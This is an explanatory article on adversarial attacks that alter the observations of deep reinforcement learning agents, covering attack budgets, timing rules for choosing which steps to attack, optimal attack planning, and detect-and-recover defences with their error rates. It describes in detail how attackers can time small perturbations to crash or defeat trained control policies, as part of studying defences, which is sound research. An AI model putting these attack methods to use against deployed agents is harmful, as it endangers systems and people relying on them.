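# Recovering clean observations after an attack in reinforcement learning, and how recovery errors accumulate

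## Observation attacks and the detect-and-recover defence

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games, control simulated robots and trade in financial markets. An agent chooses its actions based on observations, such as sensor readings or screen images, so anyone who can tamper with them can make a well-trained agent act badly without changing the agent itself. One defence checks each observation for tampering and, when it detects any, gives the agent an estimate of what it should have observed. The agent may have to act on these estimates for many steps, and an error in one estimate can carry over into the next.

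### The agent and its task

*Cart Pole*, a documentation page for the Gymnasium library of simulated tasks, describes an example in which an agent balances a pole hinged to the top of a cart on a track. At each time step, the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from upright, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the maximum total reward is 500.

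The cart, the pole and the physics that moves them make up the environment. Its actual condition at step $t$ is the true state, $s_t$. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The return is the total reward over an episode.

Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability of each next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the return as $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$,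 is the expected discounted return from starting in $s$ and following the policy $\pi$.

### What an observation attack changes

An observation attack alters what a trained agent observes while it is running, in order to lower its return. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a compact definition. The attacker looks at the true state $s_t$ and puts an altered version $o_t$ in its place. The policy picks an action from $o_t$, and the environment moves on from $s_t$:

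$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The attacker never touches the cart. All the harm arrives through the agent's own action.

The problem would be trivial without an attack budget, which limits how much the attacker can change the observation. The budget is usually a distance $\epsilon$ from the clean observation within which $o_t$ must stay, and most often this means that no single number may change by more than $\epsilon$. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* prints a sample cart-pole observation that rounds to (0.0123, −0.0099, 0.0235, 0.0146). The third number is the pole's angle in radians, a lean of about 1.3 degrees to the right. Under a budget of 0.05, an attacker could show the agent −0.0265 instead, a lean of about 1.5 degrees to the left. A sensible policy would then push the cart left to bring it under the pole, which would tip the pole further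 to the right. The change is small compared with the 12-degree lean that ends the episode, but when the pole is nearly upright, the sign of the angle determines which way the policy pushes.

A budget can also cover a whole episode. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) limits the size of the whole sequence of alterations, so the attacker may concentrate them in a few steps or make smaller ones over many steps. If the budget limits the number of attacked steps, the attacker needs a timing rule to choose which steps to attack.

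Wu and colleagues list observations as one of five attack targets, along with the environment, rewards, actions and policies. An action attack leaves the agent's observation intact and corrupts its output. In the model of *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the agent observes $s_t$ correctly and chooses $a_t$, but the environment receives $a_t + \delta_t$, so cleaning the observation would not help. Attacks on rewards or training data corrupt what the policy learns during training. An observation attack targets a trained policy that works well on clean input, so repairing the input is a possible defence.

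### The state-adversarial model

The standard model of the problem comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds one part to the usual five: for each state $s$, a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show. The attacker is a fixed function $\nu$ that picks one member of $B(s)$ for each $s$. For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest such attacker satisfies

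$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{o \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid o) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\bigr]$$

The last term makes the attacker plan ahead. The best alteration may leave the agent's immediate reward unchanged but steer the agent towards a state from which it loses a lot of reward later.

Zhang and colleagues use a toy environment with three states to show how badly a normally optimal policy can do under attack. The attacker shows the agent the second state when it is in the first, and the first state when it is in either of the others. The policy that is optimal without an attacker then earns no reward, while a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some. They also prove that there may be no best policy in this model, because doing better from one state can mean doing worse from another.

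That proof covers only memoryless policies, which act on the current observation alone. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent with memory could get more reward than any memoryless policy by detecting and exploiting patterns in the sequence of observations. Detect-and-recover is one practical way to use memory.

There is also a bound on the damage. The gap between a policy's clean value and its value under the strongest attacker, which *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) terms the robustness gap, is at most

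$$\alpha \cdot \max_{s}\max_{o \in B(s)} D_{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid o)\bigr), \qquad \alpha = 2\Bigl[1 + \tfrac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigr]\max|R|$$

where $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far the action probabilities shift; with two actions it is simply the change in the probability of pushing left. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, while no discounted return can exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out unless the probabilities shift by less than about half a percentage point. Its use is as a guide to training: a policy whose actions barely change within $B(s)$ gives the attacker little to work with.

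### Hardening the policy

One response to observation attacks is to train a policy that tolerates them. Zhang and colleagues did this by penalising the policy during training if its actions changed when the observation moved within the attack budget. On Inverted Pendulum, a close relative of cart-pole, their ordinary agent scored 1000 without attack and 92 under the strongest attack they tried. An agent trained with this penalty scored 1000 in both conditions, though a version trained with a different way of estimating the penalty averaged only 423 under attack. Mixing attacked observations into the training data instead gave scores of 39 and 82 under attack, worse than with no defence.

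Those results are from 2020, and stronger attackers followed. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, observe that the penalty did not protect agents well enough against these attackers. Researchers then trained an attacker by reinforcement learning too, alternating between training it and training the agent. This roughly doubles the number of training steps in the environment, and Nakanishi and colleagues designed their method to avoid the extra steps.

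Hardening can also reduce reward when nobody is attacking. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, measured this on four simulated robots. They compared ordinary training, training against the strongest attacker, and their own method, BARPO, which moderates the attacker's strength. The table gives the average return without attack, then the return under the worst of six attacks.

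| Task | Ordinary training | Strongest-attacker training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5024 / 2825 |

Training against the strongest attacker cut the clean return by between 32% and 72%. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of finding a good policy during training rather than to a conflict between clean performance and robustness. In theory, if no permitted alteration changes which action is best, the policy that is optimal without an attacker is also the most robust one. But a very strong attacker during training lowers the score of every fragile policy. The learning algorithm then gets stuck on policies that are robust but perform poorly, because it would have to pass through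 low-scoring fragile policies to reach better ones. Training against the moderated attacker restored most of the clean return, to within 7% of ordinary training or above it, so a large sacrifice of clean reward looks avoidable, at least on these tasks. However, even the BARPO agents lost between 34% and 64% of their clean return under the worst attack.

### Repairing the input

The alternative to retraining is to leave the policy unchanged and process the observations before they reach it. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) argues for this approach because retraining can lower performance when there is no attack and requires gathering experience under attack, which is unsafe on a real machine. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, adds that adversarial training requires heavy computation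 and may not work against attacks that were not used in training.

The detector decides at each step whether someone has altered the observation, and it can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm replaces a good observation with an estimate, so this defence can also reduce performance when there is no attack. A missed attack passes the altered observation to a policy that hasn't been hardened against attacks. Even when the detector correctly identifies an attack, the agent still depends on how closely the recovery model, which computes the replacement, approximates the true observation.

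An attacker can also target the defence itself. For this reason, *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation* (Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues, 2022) avoids neural networks in both the detector and the recovery model. It cites earlier work in which a single altered input fooled both a classifier and the network protecting it. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and takes it into account, would look for such inputs.

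Nakanishi and colleagues illustrate a subtler difference with an agent that must cross a valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, and the wide one is better in fog. A hardened policy can learn to take the wide bridge when its view may be unreliable. An agent given repaired observations still runs the clear-weather policy, so it heads for the narrow bridge and relies on those observations being accurate enough to keep it from falling off.

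The two approaches can be combined, and some methods fall between them. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) has the agent consider which true states could lie behind an observation and choose the action with the best worst-case outcome across them. As of June 2026, *RoAd-RL* had found no defence that works against every attack.

### One step of detect-and-recover

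Some notation is needed to follow the loop.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $s_t$ | the true state; where the agent sees images, the unaltered image |
| $o_t$ | the observation that arrives; equal to $s_t$ unless an attacker has altered it |
| $\hat s_t$ | the recovery model's replacement for $o_t$ |
| $z_t$ | the value the policy acts on: $o_t$ if the detector accepts it, $\hat s_t$ if not |
| $e_t = \lVert \hat s_t - s_t \rVert$ | the recovery error, the distance between replacement and true observation |

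In the earlier example of the leaning pole, the true angle is 0.0235 and the attacker shows −0.0265. The numbers for the defence are invented for illustration.

1. The agent receives $o_t$, with its angle of −0.0265.
2. The detector compares $o_t$ with what the recent past leads it to expect. From the stored values and the last push, a model of the cart predicts an angle of 0.0245. The gap of 0.051 exceeds a threshold of 0.02, so the detector flags the observation.
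3. The recovery model supplies $\hat s_t$. Here that is the prediction itself, and the recovery error in the angle is 0.001.
4. The policy acts on $z_t = \hat s_t$ and pushes right, as it would have done on the true angle.
5. The defence stores $z_t$ and the action, for use at the next step.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) proposed an early defence of this type in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*. Their agents played Atari games, and a neural network predicted each frame from earlier frames and actions. The detector compared the policy's action probabilities for the predicted and observed frames, rather than the frames themselves. If the probabilities differed greatly, the agent acted on the predicted frame. Villanueva and colleagues checked whole transitions (previous state, action, reward and new state) against a store of normal ones, and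 built the replacement observation from the nearest matches.

### Cleaning a sequence instead of a single image

Much of the work on detecting tampered observations began with image classifiers, which face similar attacks. A classifier can reject a suspicious image, but Lin and colleagues point out that an agent must still choose an action, for example because the pole it is balancing is falling.

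If a poor replacement observation leads to a wrong action, the next true state is worse than it would have been, and a perfect observation at the next step does not undo that. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) measured this lasting effect in robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. The attack was a visible patch in the scene, and the defence was an adapter trained to cope with it, switched on after a delay. Increasing the delay from one chunk (a short block of actions) to five reduced success from 47.4% to 20.5% on one set of tasks and from 88.1% to 39.3% on another. The adapter was the same and the patch stayed in view throughout, so the loss came from what had happened before the adapter switched on. This defence differs from detect-and-recover, but a late detector would face the same difficulty.

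In another respect, the agent is better off than the classifier, because its defence can check each observation against a history instead of having only a single photograph to examine. The agent has a record of where the cart was and which way it pushed, and the cart can move only so far in one step. To avoid detection, an altered observation has to fit that record as well as fool the policy. An alteration that flips the sign of the pole's angle from one step to the next fits the record badly.

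The advantage lasts only as long as the record is accurate. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that earlier frames might also have been altered, but argued that this would have little effect on the prediction because the attacker designs the alterations to fool the policy, not the predictor. That holds for the attacker they assumed, who was unaware of the defence, but an adaptive attacker could try to fool the predictor too. Step 5 of the loop creates a further problem even without an adaptive attacker, because the defence stores its own estimate after a flagged step. After an isolated attack, the next clean observation starts to put correct values back into the record. During a run of attacks, with no clean observations in between, each new replacement depends on earlier ones, so the 0.001 error in the pole's angle becomes part of the next prediction.

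## Which moments are attacked, and what the attacks cost

An attacker who can alter only some of an agent's observations has to choose which ones. The choice matters a lot because an agent may play on almost unharmed through a hundred altered observations but lose a point in Pong because of two. An observation attack does harm only through the agent's actions, so the damage to an undefended agent depends on how much a wrong action matters at that moment.

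### Why some steps matter more than others

Suppose the cart-pole agent pushes the wrong way while the pole is nearly upright. The pole leans a little further, and the agent corrects it over the next few steps. If the pole is at 11 degrees and still falling, the same mistake can carry it past the 12-degree limit and end the episode. If that happened at step 50, the agent would miss 450 of the 500 available points of reward.

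The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. If an attacker alters only the observation at step $t$ and this changes the agent's action from $a$ to $a'$, the expected loss from that step onwards is $Q_\pi(s_t,a) - Q_\pi(s_t,a')$. In a state where all actions have nearly equal values, altering the observation can do little harm, however large the alteration.

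For an episode with several altered observations, the losses add up as follows:

$$V_\pi(s_0) - V_{\text{attacked}}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(V_\pi(s_t) - Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The average is over attacked episodes. Each term is the expected return lost through the action at step $t$ if the agent behaves normally from then on, and steps without an attack contribute zero on average. (The formula holds because $Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected reward plus $\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})$, so successive values cancel and only the clean value and the attacked return remain.) The states $s_t$ are those the agent reaches under attack. An early alteration that doesn't reduce the expected return by itself can therefore make a later one more harmful, by bringing the agent to a state where mistakes lose more return.

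Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into something measurable. They define the criticality of step $t$ as the expected loss of discounted return when random actions replace the agent's own for $n$ consecutive steps:

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

where $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with those $n$ actions randomised. To estimate it, they save the state of a game, replay it many times with different random actions and compare the rewards with those of the undisturbed game. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, one random action usually had very little effect, while 16 in a row were usually enough to hurt the agent even at moments that looked unimportant.

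They also computed a safety margin for each step, which is the number of random actions the agent can take before the expected loss exceeds a chosen tolerance. The 5% of steps with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses in the game. Random actions are a mild test because some match the agent's own choice. An attacker who can induce any action at these steps would do at least as much damage.

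### Timing rules

Let $b_t = 1$ if the attacker alters the observation at step $t$ and $b_t = 0$ otherwise. If the attacker can alter at most $\Gamma$ observations, then $\sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$. Five rules for setting $b_t$ cover most of the literature.

| Timing rule | The attacker sets $b_t = 1$ when |
|---|---|
| Every step | always |
| Random share | a random draw with probability $p$ comes up, whatever the state |
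| Preference gap | $\max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t) \ge \beta$ |
| High value | $V_\pi(s_t) \ge v_{\text{high}}$ |
| Low value | $V_\pi(s_t) \le v_{\text{low}}$ |

In the earliest work, including *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), the attacks altered every observation. Attacking a random share of steps is mainly useful as a comparison, because it shows how much damage a given number of attacks does without deliberate timing. The preference gap is a guess at which steps are critical, based on the policy's own action probabilities.

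Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked when the estimated value was high, to disrupt the agent when it was close to a reward. An attacker could instead choose moments when the estimated value is low, because the agent is then close to failure and has little room to recover from another mistake.

Whether the high-value or low-value rule makes sense depends on how the task gives rewards. In Pong, the reward comes when a player wins a point, so a high value can mean that the agent is about to score. In cart-pole, every step earns 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no time limit, a well-balanced pole has a value near 100, and a pole that will fall in ten steps has a value of about 9.6. The high-value rule would therefore select steps where a wrong push is easiest to correct, and the low-value rule would select steps where it may make the pole fall. Neither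 rule accounts for whether the action still matters. In Pong, when the ball has already passed the agent's paddle, the value is low and no action can save the point.

The two rules should also produce different patterns of attacks over time. A successful attack tends to lower the value of the states that follow. This can stop the attack under the high-value rule until the agent has recovered, but it keeps the attack going under the low-value rule, so a run of attacks seems more likely there. However, the low-value rule may never trigger an attack on a good agent that rarely reaches low-value states by itself.

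### The strategically-timed attack

The preference-gap rule comes from Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a separate paper from the visual-foresight defence of the same year. They start from the problem an ideal attacker would solve, which is to choose all the $b_t$ and all the alterations $\delta_t$ together so as to minimise the agent's return:

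$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\ R_1(s_1 + b_1\delta_1, \dots, s_L + b_L\delta_L) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

If any number of steps can be attacked, an episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible attack schedules, which is more than $10^{150}$ for 500 steps, and each choice changes what the agent observes later. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the search with two separate shortcuts. They use the preference gap, the difference between the agent's probabilities for its most and least preferred actions, to decide when to attack. They then alter the observation to make the agent take the action it originally preferred least, changing no pixel by more than about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

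The gap needs action probabilities, which the A3C learning algorithm provides directly. The DQN algorithm learns action values instead, so they converted these into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/T}}$$

with the constant $T$ set to 1. Raising the threshold $\beta$ makes the attack rarer.

Their Pong example illustrates the rule with two frames of the same game. At step 25, the ball is far from the agent's paddle, the policy has no strong preference between moving up and down, and a small alteration does not affect the reward. At step 84, the ball is close and the policy strongly prefers to move up. The same kind of alteration makes the agent move down and miss the ball.

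They tested agents trained with DQN and A3C on five Atari games: Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. For each game they varied $\beta$ to find the smallest share of steps they could attack and still reduce the score as much as attacking every step. This share averaged 25%. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most games, though not in Pong.

The benchmark was an attack on every step, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of good timing from the effect of attacking a quarter of all steps, which is still a lot. Kos and Song provide a better test, though only for one A3C agent playing one game, Pong. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, did little harm, while altering about 120 frames chosen by the high-value rule was much more effective. Since the two attacks altered almost the same number of frames, the difference must come from which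 frames they altered.

A more recent comparison shows how much the answer depends on the task. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* measures a step's importance by the gap in action values, $\max_a Q(s_t,a) - \min_a Q(s_t,a)$. To attack a quarter of the steps, the attacker strikes when this gap is in the top quarter of those seen so far, unless it has already attacked more than a quarter of the steps. It replaces the true image with a realistic generated one, such as a street scene with a pedestrian removed, rather than slightly changing each pixel. The table shows average scores over ten runs for an undefended DQN agent that receives the true image at all other steps. The last column is calculated from the scores.

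| Task | No attack | A quarter of steps | Every step | Share of the full loss caused by a quarter of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | over 99% |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 20.8 | 9.8 | 64% |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.6 | 1.2 | 44% |
| Doom | 75.4 | 55.0 | −354.0 | 5% |

The 2017 finding that attacking a quarter of the steps is enough holds in Pong but fails badly in Doom. Pong is a lenient test because a game ends when one side has 21 points, so the score cannot fall below −21. Once attacks on a quarter of the steps have brought it there, further attacks cannot lower it.

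### Where the preference gap misleads

The preference gap measures how strongly a policy favours an action, not how much reward depends on that choice. A trained policy may choose one action almost every time even though the alternative is only slightly worse. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports this mismatch in the car-racing simulator TORCS. The preference gap was largest on a straight stretch of road, where the agent earns reward quickly but can easily correct its steering. The car was in danger about 40 steps later, at a corner, where it was less stable.

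They instead trained a model of the environment to predict an attack's consequences. In the model, they tried each possible sequence of wrong actions over the next $N$ steps and compared the predicted state at step $t+M$ with the state the agent would otherwise have reached. In TORCS, they measured danger by the car's distance from the centre of the road, and attacked only if doing so would change this distance by more than a threshold. One attacked step was enough to make the car crash, while the preference-gap rule needed about 80 steps of a 400-step episode for the same effect. In Pong, their method needed two consecutive attacked steps, while the preference-gap rule needed six.

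These very low numbers depend on Sun and colleagues' generous assumption that a suitable alteration could always make the agent perform whichever action the attacker wanted. Under a tight budget $\epsilon$, some of those actions might be out of reach, and the attacker would then need to attack more steps or different ones. The attacker also had to know enough about each task to define danger, for example as distance from the road's centre.

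Grushin and colleagues checked gaps of this kind against their replayed games and found errors in both directions. In Beamrider, many moments had a large gap but almost no loss from random actions. In Pong, the network appeared to underestimate the importance of some situations, even though the agent scored between 20 and 21 out of 21. An agent can evidently play very well even if its action preferences don't reliably indicate which moments are critical.

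### Attacking as a decision problem

A threshold rule judges one step at a time. Later work treats the whole attack as a sequence of decisions, with the trained agent as part of the attacker's environment. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is itself a Markov decision process. For observation attacks, its parts are:

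- the state is the true state $s$;
- the attacker's action is the observation $o$ to show, chosen from the permitted set $B(s)$;
- the next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)$;
- the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

The equation for $\tilde V$ in the state-adversarial model is the solution of this process, written from the agent's side. McMahan and colleagues extend the construction to attacks on true states, actions and rewards. They prove that an attacker can compute the best attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy. An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the policy can learn the best attack with ordinary reinforcement learning, by playing repeated episodes against the same policy. Finding the best defence, by contrast, is NP-hard when observation attacks are possible, so no efficient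 general method is known or expected.

A limit on the number of attacked steps fits into the same framework if the attacker's state also includes $k$, the number of alterations left. Let $J_k(s,o)$ be the agent's expected return when it observes $o$ in state $s$ and the attacker has $k$ alterations left for later steps:

$$J_k(s,o) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma W_k(s')\bigr]$$

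$$W_k(s) = \min\Bigl\{ J_k(s,s),\ \min_{o \in B(s)} J_{k-1}(s,o) \Bigr\}, \qquad W_0 = V_\pi$$

An attacker with $k$ alterations left can use one now or leave the observation alone and keep all $k$. Attacking now is worthwhile only if it hurts the agent more than saving the alteration would. The best threshold for attacking therefore depends on the situation. For example, an attacker with one alteration left should wait for a better moment than an attacker with fifty.

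The equations also account for alterations that prepare for later ones. In the Pong attack by Sun and colleagues, the paddle could still get back to the ball after one wrong move, but not after two in a row. A rule that considers only the damage from a single altered step would miss this attack because the first alteration does no damage by itself, but an attacker that plans ahead would find it.

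The damage also depends on which wrong action the attacker aims for. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) construct a small grid world in which the agent earns 1 at one square and loses 1 at another. The best and worst routes both turn right at the same junction. An attacker who always pushes the agent away from its preferred action makes it less likely to turn right there, which helps to keep it from the worst square. The attacker would do the most damage at the junction by leaving the observation unaltered. Attacking every step therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the possible damage, and neither does the score that Lin and colleagues used as their benchmark. In a second grid world, an attacker who can choose when to attack may still do less than the maximum damage, because the altered observation induces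 a wrong action that isn't the one leading to the worst square.

The choice of alteration can matter a great deal even when the timing is the same. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary agent controlling the simulated robot Walker2d at every step, with $\epsilon = 0.05$. Alterations designed to change the agent's action as much as possible reduced its average return from 4620 to 4469. Alterations guided by a learned estimate of action values, which takes later reward into account, reduced it to 914.

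Exact planning requires a manageable number of states, which rules out most tasks with camera images. Sun and colleagues approximated it by training an attacker with the agent's reward reversed. At each step, the attacker's network determines whether to attack and which action to induce, without a hand-made measure of danger. It defeated agents on four simulated control tasks by attacking one to five steps. In Pong, it needed three steps, one more than the attack with the hand-made measure, so learning the schedule did not guarantee the best one. The training procedure stops attacks once the limit is reached, but the network receives only the current state, not the number of alterations left. It therefore cannot compare attacking now with waiting for a better opportunity as precisely as the equations above do.

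### Number, criticality and consecutiveness

A figure such as "25% of steps attacked" does not show how critical those steps are or whether they are consecutive.

Even the number of attacked steps can be ambiguous. Kos and Song computed a new alteration every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame, whereas the attack was weak when the frames in between were left clean. Reusing the alteration took no more computing than leaving those frames clean, but the agent received ten times as many altered frames. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* includes a second version of its attack, which steers the agent towards bad actions at a quarter of the steps and also shows it generated images at all the others, to keep the false observations consistent. The undefended agent scored −326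 in Doom under this version, compared with 55 when it saw the true image between attacks. Both results are labelled 0.25. Since the second version alters every observation, the comparison cannot separate the effect of more alterations from the effect of never seeing a clean observation.

Criticality depends on the agent as well as the task, because a better policy can recover from mistakes that a weaker one can't. It also depends on how many mistakes follow, which is why Grushin and colleagues include $n$ in their definition. Varying $t$ with $n$ fixed shows which moments matter. The effect of a longer disturbance can be seen by increasing $n$ at a fixed $t$, but this increases both the number of wrong actions and the length of the run. Testing whether it matters that the mistakes are consecutive would require comparing $n$ mistakes in a row with $n$ equally critical mistakes spread out.

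Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, search for critical states across whole episodes. Their attacker is a rival player who cannot alter observations, but the search would suit other attacks. They train a switch that selects the states in which a random action replaces the victim's own, so as to minimise the victim's return while keeping the number of replacements between two limits. The method does not constrain whether the chosen steps are adjacent.

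Timing rules that make the same number of attacks can produce runs of consecutive attacked steps with very different lengths. For example, an attacker might alter 125 steps of a 500-step episode. If each step has an independent 25% chance of attack, the episode contains about 94 separate runs with an average length of 1.3 steps, and fewer than one run in 250,000 lasts ten steps or more. Preference gaps and values usually change gradually, so a rule that attacks when they cross a threshold can produce much longer runs. In Pong, the ball takes many frames to approach the paddle, and a threshold rule might fire throughout five approaches, producing five runs of 25 steps each.

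If an undefended agent acts on the current observation alone, a run of attacks does extra damage only through its effect on the true state, because the agent cannot correct one mistake before making the next. It can choose a sensible action again as soon as it receives a clean observation, even if the ball is already out of reach. An agent with a recovery model faces the same danger and must also rely on its own estimates for all 25 steps.

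## Detecting that an observation has been altered

How often a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms depends on what it compares and on where its threshold lies.

### What detectors compare

Most detectors fall into four groups. In the table, a transition means the previous observation, the action, the new observation and sometimes the reward.

| What the detector compares | What it needs | What it can miss |
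|---|---|---|
| The latest transition with those from normal running | A record of clean running, or a model trained on one | Alterations smaller than the task's ordinary variation; false observations that follow plausibly from the last one |
| The observation with its reconstruction | A network trained to reproduce clean observations | Alterations that the network also reproduces well |
| The action chosen from the observation with the action chosen from a prediction | A prediction model and the policy's action probabilities | Alterations that leave the action unchanged; attacks that also corrupt the prediction |
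| The policy's loss at the observation with its loss close by | The gradients of the policy network and one clean run | Alterations that don't come from a search around the true observation |

*Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2024) uses a small maze to show why a detector should examine transitions rather than single observations. An agent moves up one cell, but the attacker alters its observation to show that it moved up two. The agent could normally be in either cell, so the false observation doesn't look unusual by itself. But the agent has never moved two cells in one step, so a detector that checks the whole transition flags it.

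Transition tests can also miss some alterations. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task. Several detected perturbed observations reliably, but delayed observations were hard to detect. This is probably because a delayed observation is genuine and follows naturally from the equally delayed one before it, so the only mismatch is with the action between them.

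Reconstruction tests usually rely on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, as in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*. A large difference between the input and the rebuilt version suggests that the input is unlike the training data. But Mittag and colleagues warn that a flexible autoencoder can also rebuild some abnormal inputs well. An autoencoder that checks one observation at a time would probably also accept a genuine frame shown at the wrong moment.

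Comparing actions, as Lin and colleagues did with their predicted frames, has the advantage of ignoring alterations that don't affect what the agent does. In a detect-and-recover loop, though, such an alteration may still do harm later, because the defence stores the altered observation and bases its next prediction on it.

### Thresholds and their costs

A detector usually computes a score for each step and flags the step if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

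Error rates that look small for a single image add up over an episode. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the defence makes about 10 needless replacements in 1,000 clean steps, or 5 in a full cart-pole episode. If false alarms are independent, fewer than 1% of such episodes have none. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of at least one miss in 100 independent attacks is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

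Detection errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because neighbouring observations resemble each other. If misses cluster, fewer episodes contain a miss at the same average miss rate, but the detector may miss several altered observations in a row. In Pong, where two consecutive wrong moves can lose a point, a run of misses could be worse than the same number spread over the game.

A false alarm does little harm if the recovery model replaces the clean observation accurately. A missed attack can have no effect or ruin the rest of the episode, depending on how critical the step is. A good detection threshold therefore depends on the recovery model and the task as well as the detector, but AUROC does not account for the recovery model or the task.

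*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares 15 detectors on six tasks, including simulated robots and a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, with ten separately trained policies for each task. The disturbances were persistent faults and changes in the environment, not deliberate attacks. When thresholds were set to catch 95% of disturbed steps, the detector with the fewest false alarms flagged 12.8% of clean steps.

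Suppose an attacker alters 10 out of 1,000 observations. A detector with these rates would catch 9 or 10 of them and also flag about 127 clean observations, so 93% of its flags would be false alarms. When attacks are rare, the recovery model mostly replaces observations that were already correct.

Some of these false alarms come from applying one threshold to a whole episode. Mittag and colleagues found that scores drift even when nothing is wrong, because some phases of an episode are harder to predict than others. Their remedy was to compare each score $x_t$ with the mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of clean scores at the same time step:

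$$z_t = \frac{|x_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

Drift can also make a detector look better than it is. If a disturbance starts a third of the way through an episode and the researcher compares scores from before and after that point, any detector whose scores normally rise over time will appear to have detected it. One detector in the earlier benchmark had an AUROC of 0.90 on this comparison but only 0.54 when its scores were compared with clean scores from the same time steps. In the larger study, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find a disturbance in episodes that contained none.

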